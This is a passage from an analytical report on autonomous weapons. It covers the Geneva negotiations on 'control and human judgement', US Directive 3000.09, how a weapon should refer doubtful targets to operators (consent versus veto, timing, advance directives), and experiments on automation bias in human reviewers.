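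Anti-personnel mines provide a precedent. Gisel describes them as an old kind of autonomous weapon, banned because they can't tell a soldier from a civilian. States first tried restricting their use, and a 1996 protocol allowed armies to lay long-lasting ones only in marked and guarded areas. The following year, most states concluded that this wasn't enough and agreed to a complete ban. The United States, Russia and China never joined it, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving. A clear rule is easy to recognise, but states can still refuse to join it or withdraw from it.

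A ban also has a drawback. It would forbid a gun that covers a sealed strip of ground where nobody but an attacker could be, even if that gun would make fewer mistakes than a nervous sentry. If Heller is right about the future, this drawback could grow. Russia argued at a meeting in September that autonomous weapons could reduce harm and said it saw no convincing case for new prohibitions, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript. But nobody has yet shown that such weapons work against people in real fighting, where a surrendering man may have a second to make himself understood. On present evidence the ban seems right. States could lift it later if the evidence changed, but they could not bring back people killed in the meantime.

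A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would not help the driver on the village road. The weapon above him is programmed to find launchers, so its profile represents an object, and he would die because his vehicle wrongly matched it. The ICRC therefore wants a further rule that limits autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. That rule would exclude a bus that soldiers borrowed for a morning, but a rocket launcher would still qualify. The ban would also leave some borderline cases. For instance, it is unclear whether a profile for motorcycles "represents" a person if the rider's outline is part of it. Lawyers could settle that before anyone builds the weapon, though, so they would not have to decide within 90 seconds.

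### "Appropriate levels of human judgment" in American policy

The January 2023 version of US Directive 3000.09 requires designers to make autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". US policy uses neither a ban nor a numbered scale.

The important word is "appropriate", which American officials have long explained as deliberately flexible because the right level of human judgement differs between weapons, missions and kinds of warfare. The Congressional Research Service has explained that the standard requires broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. A commander who picks the weapon, the area, the time limit and the target profile may therefore have exercised appropriate judgement without seeing the vehicle that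 the weapon strikes.

The directive also requires those who authorise or operate the weapons to do so with appropriate care and in line with the law of war. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Operator-supervised weapons that defend a base or ship against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from that review. This exemption is close to the exception that Amoroso and Tamburrini would make.

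The "appropriate" standard gives little guidance to an operator with a half-covered vehicle on his screen, because it requires as much judgement as the case needs without specifying how much that is. In practice, his guidance comes from the weapon's design and his orders, including a separate instruction in the directive about when a weapon should stop or ask the operator. The flexibility is justified, since no single level of judgement suits both a missile defence gun and a loitering drone, but it makes the standard's strictness depend on the person assessing the circumstances.

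States in Geneva disputed the same flexibility. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that several states pressed in March 2026 for binding language requiring human judgement and control over a weapon's whole life cycle, from design onwards. According to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, the United States was still seeking flexibility on human judgement when the talks ended in September.

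### From "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement"

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiaries. The treaty's expert group had to formulate "elements" of a possible instrument by consensus, without deciding whether it would be binding.

The central sentence of the December 2025 draft began "Context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" and tied that need to compliance with international law. The draft then listed the measures required. People had to assess the legal obligations and be able to anticipate and control the weapon's effects, partly by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. The weapon could not significantly alter its own mission parameters without human intervention. It also had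 to allow deactivation in time "and/or" contain a mechanism to destroy or disable it.

Because of that "and/or", a drone that nobody can contact could satisfy the requirement by blowing itself up when its fuel runs low. None of the measures required a weapon to refer a doubtful case to a person.

The chair also moved the sentence from the part of the draft on existing law to the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. This matters for the ICRC's argument, which is based on whom the law addresses. If the law already requires people to assess each attack, the sentence only makes an existing duty explicit. But if the sentence belongs with the new obligations, a state that rejects it can claim to have broken no rule.

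During the final week, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, the phrase "human judgement and control" became "control and human judgement". "Human" plainly covered both nouns in the old order, but the new order leaves it unclear whether it also covers "control". Israel welcomed the change, arguing that the old phrase, read as one concept, suggested that people must continuously control a running weapon, whereas they can also exercise judgement through design, mission planning and the decision to activate. The United Kingdom argued that human control is only one part of the controls that a weapon may need. Portugal insisted that control must be human. Greece preferred the original but could accept the new wording because the text made clear that people exercise the control.

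The group formally adopted its report on 4 September, although the session ran into the early hours of the 5th. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists it as the meeting's final report. The table compares the report with the December draft, and its information on what the group cut comes from Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

| | December 2025 draft | September 2026 report |
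|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Human judgement and control", qualified as context-appropriate | "Control and human judgement" |
| Body of law | International law, in particular the law of war | The law of war only |
| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | No reference |
| Stages | Design, development and use | No reference to design or development |

Accounts differ on which body of law the requirement refers to. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented it as a means of complying with international law applicable in armed conflict, which sounds wider than Human Rights Watch's summary. Israel had objected to a general reference to international law because it might bring in obligations from other fields, such as human rights.

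In an August working paper, the ICRC praised a July draft that required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The September report contains none of these terms, according to Human Rights Watch, which blames Russia and the United States for weakening the text. The chair had explained on the morning of 3 September that some delegations did not regard them as agreed terms in the law of war, according to the United Nations transcript. A commander needs a weapon to be predictable and reliable to assess an attack before launch, so dropping these requirements weakens the case for letting him make the assessment at that stage.

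### How states read the new wording

The subtitle of *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on the international law blog EJIL:Talk!, is "Consensus Without Agreement?", which fits what states said about the human role.

States differ on whether the phrase "control and human judgement" creates any duty. On the last evening, Türkiye stated for the record that the phrase sets no legal standard beyond the existing law of war, and that "must" in the text binds each state only to the extent of its existing obligations. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so it may read the text as requiring less of it than of its neighbours. Panama had earlier called human control the central issue in the discussion, in part because courts need it to establish who is responsible for a war crime.

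There is more agreement on timing. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that in 2025 the chair asked whether "context-appropriate" meant that people could sometimes exercise control indirectly, before the weapon selects a target. By September the answer was clearly yes. Italy described control as something that people exercise "directly or indirectly", and Türkiye denied that the text requires constant direct control in every phase. Singapore had opposed a proposal that people keep the capacity to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation, citing air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and nobody could usefully intervene. Bangladesh, however, worried that "indirectly" would let human involvement become remote or merely procedural.

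Canada and the ICRC disagreed about the list of measures. Canada holds that the measures depend on the context and are neither existing obligations nor ones that must all be met together. The ICRC had earlier told the same meeting that all of them are necessary for any autonomous weapon and that only the details should vary. It noted that the measures are already loose, since they set no maximum area or duration. Russia holds that each state should choose its own forms and methods of control.

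The American delegation praised the paragraphs on the human role as a critical advance but wanted more work on how the existing rules apply and on when states should review modified weapons. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

States agree more closely on which weapons the text covers. Before adoption, the chair recorded his understanding that whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on what it can do, whatever its designers intended. In the United Nations transcript of that session, he also says that the exception for targets people have picked out themselves covers a particular enemy formation, but not a category within which the weapon selects the objects to strike. The weapon on the village road, which looks for rocket launchers in general, therefore counts as autonomous.

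What its crew must do about the half-covered vehicle is much less settled. On Türkiye's reading, the commander may have done enough by planning the mission properly. The ICRC's reading requires him to control the effects of this particular attack, and he can't do that if nobody knows whether the vehicle is a lorry.

### The November conference

The states party met again in the week of 16 November 2026 to decide what to do with the report. A majority supported a treaty: Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules, 70 of them members of the convention. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed opening such negotiations, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). But the convention works by consensus, so a single member can block a decision. Activists blamed Russia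 and the United States for weakening the decision made at this meeting.

In the early hours of 21 November, the conference gave the expert group two years to "elaborate" an instrument. Anews reports that the group will also recommend the instrument's legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. The states disagree most about this question, which they postponed by consensus and will also have to decide by consensus.

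Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to a UN General Assembly committee resolution from the month before, in which 163 states had called for negotiations. The General Assembly decides by majority, so a treaty could start there without Russian or American consent, but South Africa, India and South Korea all warned in September against splitting the work between forums. A treaty without the main producers of these weapons would bind mostly states that don't make them. The mine ban had the same limit at first, but it also made mines harder to sell and to justify.

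Until states reach an agreement, Article 57 and the rules of distinction and proportionality still apply to the village road, along with each military's orders to its own crews. A Russian, a Turkish and an American operator could all endorse "control and human judgement" and still have quite different instructions for a vehicle their software can't identify.

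## How a decision is handed back in time

Even if a crew has firm orders that a person must decide every doubtful case, the weapon may still strike a half-covered vehicle without that decision. The system has to send the case to the operator while the weapon can still hold fire. Someone also has to decide beforehand what the weapon does if the operator doesn't answer.

### What sends a case back

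Five kinds of event are good reasons to return a decision to a person, but software can detect some of them far better than others.

| Event | What the weapon can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | A score below a set level | An unfamiliar object that gets a high score |
| Conditions outside the plan | Leaving the area, passing the time limit, a failed sensor | Refugees who have started using the road |
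| Doubt about legal status | Signs that designers listed, such as a red cross | Anything about the target's status that they did not list |
| Civilians appearing | People in the open and in view | People indoors, under trees or in the cab |
| Lost link | Loss of signal, almost at once | An operator who has left the screen |

A lost link is the easiest of these to detect, but it also prevents the weapon from referring the decision to an operator. An attack can sometimes continue without the link. Tan describes Ukraine's raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, in which operators selected the targets on their screens and the drones could carry on after losing the signal. People had already made the decision, and a parked military aircraft was unlikely to change its status in the last seconds. On the village road, the link may drop before the operator has seen the vehicle, so the weapon has no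 human decision to carry out.

Legal status is the hardest to detect. As with the scrap launcher on tow, if a launcher's crew are standing beside it with their hands up, the recognition software will not refer the decision to a human unless its designers listed raised hands as a reason to do so.

Some triggers concern the machine itself. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, suggests that autonomous systems should alert people when they lose sensors or communications, or meet unexpected surroundings. Her examples include the Bluebottle, an uncrewed vessel that patrols the ocean by itself until a person has to take over remotely, for instance to avoid a collision. A slow boat can usually wait for that person, but while a weapon above a moving vehicle waits, the vehicle gets closer to the village.

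### The American rule: stop or ask

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers some of these events. It requires testing and training to give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time, an area and other limits consistent with what its commander and operator intend. A weapon that can't do this must end the engagement or "obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement".

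Under the present rule, a weapon outside its limits must "obtain" input before continuing, which means it needs an answer. The 2012 version had the weapon "seek" input, so a designer could have argued that sending a question was enough. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, read the 2012 rule as adding direct control by a person to the control that designers build in beforehand. The present rule also covers supervised weapons that defend ships and bases, because they are exempt only from senior review.

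The rule does not settle when a weapon should ask rather than stop, how long it should wait, or what it should do in the meantime. It also depends on limits and intentions, not on doubt about what the target is. Software can compare a camera image only with the limits and thresholds that people wrote down, not with an intention. A lawyer could reasonably argue that doubt about a vehicle brings the rule into play, because no commander intends to hit a grain lorry. But if a lorry with a crane scores 0.99 as a launcher inside the permitted area, no limit has been broken and the weapon continues.

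Tan gives a case in which even the intention is unclear. A brigade launches a drone swarm at a specific tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered for cover by the time the swarm arrives. The directive lets a semi-autonomous weapon strike a specific group that an operator has selected, but Tan is unsure whether the swarm may now hunt for the tanks one by one. The safer reading is that the commander approved an attack on a formation in a known place. A tank that has since driven into a farmyard needs a new decision, because nobody has considered a strike there.

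The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days from early June to update the directive, an opportunity to fill these gaps. No updated text appeared to be public by early December.

### Asking, waiting and buying time

Engineers who work on "adjustable autonomy" study machines that change how much they decide for themselves. In early designs, the machine often made a one-time choice to keep a decision or give it to a person, which works badly if the person doesn't answer. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, instead propose a "transfer-of-control strategy", a planned sequence of steps in which each step depends on what has happened so far.

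The sequence can contain two types of action. One passes the decision to somebody else, or back again. The other changes what the machine has agreed with its teammates, so that a late decision causes them less trouble. The researchers used the approach in software that helped a research group with its daily activities. Such software might ask a researcher whether she will make a ten o'clock meeting, wait five minutes, move the meeting to a quarter past, and ask her again. Moving the meeting gives her more time to answer, and slightly inconveniences the colleagues who have to wait.

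To choose a sequence, the researchers use a Markov decision process. This is a model that lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads to each next situation, and the costs. The software then finds the plan with the lowest expected cost. On the village road, a plan might run like this:

1. Send the image to the operator and keep tracking the vehicle.
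2. If he hasn't answered after a set time, send it to a second reviewer at headquarters.
3. Meanwhile, ask a patrol that is due to cross the road to wait, or ask another crew to block the road ahead.
4. If the last safe moment for a strike passes without an answer, hold fire and follow the vehicle at a distance.

The third step changes the deadline. The crew has 90 seconds only because the vehicle will then be among the houses, and a crater in the road could delay it and give them ten minutes. The operator can also take the decision back without waiting for a request, or return it with an instruction to get a picture from the other side.

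The weapon's behaviour while it waits should depend on why it is waiting. If the image is poor, it should go where the view is better. If civilians have appeared, it should follow the vehicle until they are out of danger. If a sensor has failed, it should leave, because waiting won't repair the sensor. Fuel limits how long the weapon can wait. A weapon with 12 minutes of fuel that needs four minutes to reach empty ground where it can come down safely can wait for eight minutes, and must then go whether or not anybody has answered.

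The office model needs one change before it is fit for a weapon. An office assistant can rebook a meeting it wrongly cancelled, so its software can safely include "decide without the person" as a possible last step. If a weapon's software includes "strike without an answer", a wrong probability or a badly chosen cost may be enough for it to select that step. The designers should therefore leave the step out unless a commander has specifically allowed it.

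### What silence means

On Amoroso and Tamburrini's scale, a level 3 weapon needs the operator's consent to attack, while a level 4 weapon attacks unless he vetoes it. Both may give him the same screen and the same two buttons, so he may not notice which kind he is using until he fails to press a button and the weapon either holds fire or attacks.

A change in settings or orders can be enough to switch a weapon between needing an operator's approval and leaving the operator only a veto. Tan notes that Anduril marketed its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", but that its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator makes the final call on whether to engage. American doctrine may be moving towards the veto. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes an unpublished revision of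 the rules for choosing targets. The expected shift is from systems in which a person initiates actions to ones in which AI initiates them "with human monitoring", and a person who only monitors has at most a veto. However, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and the revision warns against over-reliance on AI.

The directive requires a weapon's interface to make clear which actions the operator needs to perform and which the system will perform. A screen that doesn't show what happens if the operator does nothing would fail this requirement.

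An operator's silence is poor evidence that he agrees to a strike. He may have looked and seen nothing wrong, but he may also be undecided, be helping a wounded colleague, or never have received the image. In all of these cases, the weapon holds fire under a consent rule and strikes under a veto rule.

Suppose the earlier penalties apply (20 for a wrongful strike, 1 for a missed launcher and 0.1 for asking), the vehicle has a 0.69 probability of being a launcher, and a quarter of requests to the same reviewer get no answer in time.

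| Policy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Never ask, hold fire | 0.69 |
| Ask, and hold fire on silence | 0.61 |
| Ask, and strike on silence | 1.99 |

With a veto, the crew does almost three times worse than if it had no reviewer and always held fire. The reviewer's silence doesn't change the probability that the vehicle is a launcher, so it can't justify a strike that was unjustified before the weapon sent its request.

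The same reasoning can count against holding fire. At a probability of 0.96, striking when no reply comes has an expected loss of 0.8, slightly better than 0.96 for holding. If rockets are falling on the town and a missed launcher counts as a loss of 80, striking is much better even at a probability of 0.69, with an expected loss of 6.2 against about 55 for holding. A crew that holds fire because a radio failed may be letting people die in order to follow a procedure.

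This objection is serious, and silence shouldn't mean "hold" in every attack. But the 0.69 depends on how common launchers are in the area, which the weapon can't tell. Where they are rare, a strike would probably kill a lorry driver. A commander with fresh intelligence, who knows that rockets are falling, can make that judgement at launch and authorise strikes without an answer for one area and a short time. He should then have to justify that order by the danger to the town and the evidence about the road, not by the bad radio link. Without such an order, "hold if no answer" is the right rule for the village road. The weapon can still follow the vehicle, so holding fire doesn't always mean losing it.

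Requiring consent doesn't guarantee that anyone exercises judgement. Firlej and Taeihagh quote an American statement to the Geneva talks that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve recommended strikes exercises little judgement, if any. How often this happens depends on the operators, and changing whether silence counts as approval or refusal won't settle it.

The rule is very different for a warship under missile attack. Suppose the ship's radar detects an object 9 km away, a few metres above the sea and approaching at 300 metres per second. It will arrive in 30 seconds. The ship has no holding action available, since it can't delay the missile or follow it to a safer place, so holding fire means accepting the hit. In this case the system should fire if the crew doesn't respond, and the crew should keep a veto.

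Lack of time alone doesn't justify this, because the crew on the village road is short of time too. The gun's case is different because almost nothing civilian flies like that towards a warship, and people on board will probably die if the gun doesn't fire. Suppose a mistaken shot would kill two people in a light aircraft and a missile would kill 30 sailors. If each death counts equally, the threshold for firing is a 2/32, or about 6%, chance that the target is a missile, though an attacker should still be more certain than not that it is one. People also made a decision beforehand by switching the gun to automatic, and they should switch it back when the ship approaches an airport.

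The same gun could use both rules. A light aircraft at 60 metres per second would need 150 seconds to cover the 9 km, which may be long enough for an officer to look and decide. The gun's software could require consent whenever a person has time to answer, and rely on a veto only when the object is too fast for that.

### Ninety seconds

Whether a person has time to answer depends on what they must do between the alert and the decision. On the village road, the operator might need 10 seconds to notice the alert and turn to it, 40 to understand the scene and 20 to decide. That adds up to 70 seconds, which leaves 20 of the 90. The operator's times are assumptions, and a unit should replace them with times measured with its own crews, including tired ones.

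The weapon also has to reach the vehicle. If its dive takes 15 seconds, the software has only five seconds after detecting the vehicle to send the case to the operator. If the designers allow the software 20 seconds to try to identify the vehicle itself, the operator's answer will come 15 seconds too late. An image that takes six seconds to arrive over a weak link would also be too late.

The crew could save time by letting the weapon start its dive while the operator is deciding. This is acceptable only if a weapon that has not received approval by the last safe moment breaks off by itself. If it needs an order to break off, the strike no longer requires the operator's consent and will go ahead unless the operator vetoes it.

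The timing gets worse when there are several vehicles. If one arrives every 60 seconds, each with its own 90-second window, and the operator needs 70 seconds for each, the wait grows by 10 seconds with every vehicle. The sixtieth, an hour into the shift, waits almost 10 minutes.

Because of the 15-second dive, the operator has to answer within 75 seconds of detection. The first answer takes 70 seconds. The second takes 80, including the wait, so it is too late, and every later answer will be too late if the operator works through the queue in order. He would do better to skip any vehicle he can't finish in time, but he would then answer only every other case. The other half of the possible launchers would get away under a consent rule, and under a veto the weapon would strike them without anyone having judged them.

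A second reviewer solves this if the vehicles are evenly spaced, but if three arrive together, the third still waits 70 seconds for a free reviewer. A unit that plans for the average number of cases will fail when the enemy moves several vehicles at once, which is probably when the decisions matter most. The software can help by not sending reviewers cases so weak that the weapon should hold fire anyway.

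The crew could also shorten the 40 seconds. Devitt notes that people lose concentration when a machine does little for hours, and suggests giving them a summary of what it has done. A ten-second clip of where the vehicle came from and when its crew covered it might halve the time the operator needs to understand the scene. He would then need 50 seconds per case, less than the interval between vehicles, so the queue would disappear. A summary that just reads "launcher, 90%" would be even quicker, but the operator would have no way to check the software's classification. Devitt also cites research in which people who had practised with uncertain information later decided faster in real time, so training might shorten the 20 seconds for deciding.

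### Judgement given in advance

If nobody can answer in time, people can still make part of the decision before launch. The simplest way is to limit where, when and against what the weapon may act. On the village road, the commander could end the permitted area 500 metres before the first house, so that the weapon could not strike in the most dangerous part of the approach. He could let the permission expire after half an hour, before his intelligence about traffic is out of date. He could also restrict the target profile to launchers with raised rails, which few lorries resemble. The weapon would then ignore the half-covered vehicle, along with every real launcher travelling under a cover.

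Devitt proposes a fuller form called an advance control directive, modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer speak for themselves. A commander would decide in advance what a weapon may do when it is out of contact, or when events move too fast or too slowly for people to follow. Before signing, the commander would work through many scenarios in simulation with lawyers and technical experts, slowing down fast engagements to consider each step and speeding up long patrols.

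The document would describe the machine and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it is meant for, the missions it may carry out, the commander's goals and the risks he accepts, and who is responsible for what. It should cover what the system will and won't do. During the mission, the system would compare what it finds with the scenarios in the document, follow the instructions for the one that fits, and keep a record for the commander. Devitt argues that any weapon whose use is justified should have a directive of this kind, but doesn't argue that any particular weapon is justified.

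Devitt acknowledges that much of the evidence shows advance care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because illness changes quickly and conversations beforehand rarely go deep enough. She replies that autonomous systems are easier to plan for, since people can limit what they do and the systems can't change their minds. That makes them more predictable, but it is a weakness when the plan turns out to be wrong. Nobody reads a weapon's directive at the moment it applies, whereas a doctor or relative reading a care directive at the bedside can see that the situation is not the one the patient imagined.

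Devitt also answers the objection that commanders, unlike patients, don't put themselves at risk by signing. She says they risk legal responsibility and lasting moral distress. These risks may make commanders careful, but the bigger difference is that a patient's directive has authority because it concerns her own body, whereas the lorry driver has agreed to nothing. The commander's directive can show that he thought carefully and can be held to account, but it can't make a strike permissible in the way that a patient's refusal makes it permissible to withhold treatment.

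Armies already delegate judgement to people in advance. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) describe "mission command" in *Meaningful Human Command*, which shares its title with a separate work by Devitt. Under mission command, a leader sets the purpose, the desired outcome and the acceptable risk, and trusts subordinates to work out the rest. Hepworth and colleagues give a mixed answer on whether machines can meet several of its principles. A lieutenant who finds refugees on the road understands why his orders no longer fit. Devitt notes that a detailed, phased plan nearly led British forces to disaster at Goose Green in the Falklands War, even though they had commanders on the spot who could abandon it.

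A directive can cover any doubtful case that the staff foresee. Once they have considered Tan's scattered tanks, for example, they can add an instruction to return if the formation breaks up. They can also reduce the harm from unforeseen cases by making the list of permitted situations closed, so that the weapon breaks off whenever the scene matches none of them. This works if the weapon can detect the mismatch.

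Some changes leave no trace that the weapon's sensors could detect. The two sides may agree a ceasefire ten minutes after launch, or the weapon's own side may capture the launcher and drive it away. In other cases the scene only appears to match a permitted situation. Devitt imagines a ground robot that is 95% confident it sees an enemy truck, when an opponent has put up cardboard wheels to fool it or fog makes every vehicle look like a truck. The weapon must use the same mistaken picture to choose between its instructions, so adding more instructions won't protect the driver of a grain lorry that looks like a launcher, but keeping the weapon off roads that lorries use would.

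## How well people judge the cases they are given

The case for asking a person about the vehicle on the village road relied on an invented reviewer, who wrongly approves strikes on 5% of lorries and wrongly rejects strikes on 20% of launchers. Experiments suggest that real reviewers may do much worse. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, as when an operator approves a strike on a grain lorry because the screen shows "launcher". Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's output despite good evidence that it is reliable, as when an operator dismisses a correct warning that the vehicle is a lorry.

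### Volunteers and a machine's advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest of these experiments, a survey of about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's and practised five times with feedback. They then judged ten more aircraft, each partly hidden, with seven or ten seconds for each. After most answers, a "team member" gave advice, which was right or wrong at random, and the participant could change the answer. The researchers described this adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing.

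People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after receiving its advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people who know a little about AI are overconfident in it, while those who know more understand its limits. The percentages are estimates from a statistical model, and the 16% figure is the least certain because few people scored near the top of the scale. Only 25 participants answered both questions about AI correctly.

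Changing an answer wasn't always a mistake, since the advice was sometimes right. Many participants also couldn't do the task. In the untimed practice rounds, they identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five correctly, barely better than guessing. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has good reason to listen to an adviser described as thoroughly tested.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated drone war in which volunteers were reminded that their errors could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight images for about two thirds of a second each, and a symbol on each image marked enemy fighters or civilians. One image then came back without its symbol, and the volunteers had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, though they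 didn't know its opinions were random. They could then keep or change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

| | Experiment 1 (135 people) | Experiment 2 (423 people, online) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the robot's opinion | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed the answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the second experiment, volunteers whom the robot had contradicted did worse than chance. The robot's appearance had little effect on how often people changed their answers. They did so in 65.1% of disagreements with a machine that gave its opinion in a text box and in 67.9% of disagreements with a talking humanoid.

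Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, but the volunteers had little chance to discover that the advice was worthless. They got no feedback and couldn't look at the symbols again. Two judges who are each right 72% of the time and err independently would disagree in about 40% of rounds, or nearly five out of 12. The robot disagreed with the volunteers in about six, so the number of disagreements gave little sign that its advice was worthless.

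When the robot agreed with them, volunteers who kept their answer became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, even though the robot's opinion was random and therefore no evidence that they were right. An operator who logs "high confidence" after seeing that the software agrees with him may only be reporting the confidence that its agreement gave him.

### Cadets

Trained soldiers might resist wrong advice better than civilians. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, who took the aircraft test in 2025, with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had some university education. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice, the cadets followed an AI's wrong advice an estimated 8.3% of the time, against 18.2% for the survey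 group. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, but this description made almost no difference to the survey group.

Kahn and colleagues think that military education and training with AI may explain the gap, but they acknowledge that their design can't prove it. West Point selects its students, and the public was exposed to AI during the three years between the two surveys. The cadets also knew more about AI, but in the statistical model, background in AI didn't predict who followed wrong advice. They were better at the task too, with 77% correct in practice against 52%, but the gap remained after the model allowed for this.

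The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure is probably too high. The 516 trials they count for the cadets are about as many as all the easy rounds in which a cadet had an AI adviser (236 cadets, five easy rounds each, with an AI in 44% of rounds), so the count seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who was right from the start and kept the answer was counted as having rejected correct advice.

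Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, tested moral judgement rather than identification. For three months, 62 American military cadets worked in a simulated command centre with either a humanoid robot or a human as their adviser. They then had to divide the deaths in an imagined war between soldiers and civilians, on a five-step scale. The adviser first recommended the fewest deaths overall, which on this scale meant sacrificing all the civilians to save all the soldiers. Thirty of the 62 changed their answer, in almost equal proportions with the robot and the human. The adviser then recommended the fewest civilian deaths, and 28 of those 30 changed their answer again.

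Every cadet received advice, so the study can't show how many would have changed their minds if simply asked again. The result still matters for proportionality, which no photograph can settle. If half of a group change their minds when an adviser reframes the choice, an officer who approves a strike after seeing the software's recommendation may not be independently judging the harm to civilians. The human adviser had as much influence as the robot, so replacing the software with a persuasive staff officer wouldn't remove the problem.

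### How much of the decision is the person's

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, have a way to measure how much a person contributes. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define the person's share in the outcome as

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is the outcome, such as whether the weapon fires, and Y is what the machine concluded. H(Z), the entropy of Z, measures how uncertain the outcome is. H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the machine's conclusion is known. In this model, only the operator's decision can account for the remaining uncertainty, so the ratio of H(Z | Y) to H(Z) is the operator's share.

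Suppose the software labels half of all vehicles as launchers and the operator goes against it 10% of the time, whatever the label. H(Z) is 1 and H(Z | Y) is about 0.47, so the operator's share is 47%. If he goes against the software only 1% of the time, his share is about 8%. The share is zero if he always follows the software and 100% if his decisions have no connection with its output.

Douer and Meyer conclude that a person's share is often small even when the person formally makes the final decision. But a large share is no sign of good judgement, because an operator who ignores the screen and tosses a coin gets 100%. The model also gives the operator the same share whether the weapon needs his consent or only allows him a veto, because it assumes that he always acts on his choice. That assumption doesn't hold for an operator who answers too late or not at all.

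Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the model on 60 students. Each student played a factory inspector who spotted defective parts by their length, while a red or green light showed how a machine had classified each part. Half of the students were given parts that were easy to tell apart, and the rest were given parts that were hard to tell apart. Every student worked with both a strong machine, right 87% of the time, and a weak one, right 69% of the time. Students made 100 decisions with each machine and learned after every decision whether they had been right. The predicted share assumes that a student makes the best possible use of both the part's length and the light.

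| Task | Machine | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Hard | Strong | 12% | 46% |
| Easy | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Easy | Strong | 47% | 60% |

The model predicted behaviour fairly well except when students had a hard task and an accurate machine. These students relied far too much on their own eyes, and would have done better to obey the machine's light every time. So people can trust random advice too much and good advice too little.

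If software becomes much better than people at recognising launchers, people who insist on a large share in the decision will cause more mistakes. In the factory task, however, the student and the machine were both answering the same single question. A soldier who notices that a farmer is towing the launcher to a scrapyard adds information that no score for recognising launchers would measure.

### What simulated stakes leave out

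The researchers chose at random when the advice was wrong, so these studies are good evidence that a machine's advice causes people to abandon correct answers, but poor evidence of how often a real crew would do so. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military threat detection, and ask for studies of people with relevant expertise. Real operators have months of training, other intelligence and colleagues to consult. They are also tired and perhaps frightened and, unlike the volunteers, may have to live with having killed a family.

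The experiments also differ from real weapons in that the advice was often wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. If good software is right 98% of the time, an operator may have stopped looking closely by the time it makes a mistake.

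The aircraft test also covers only cases in which people follow bad advice. It couldn't measure errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine raises no alarm. An operator would make such an error by firing on a wounded man because the software didn't mark him as protected.

### Three cases from war

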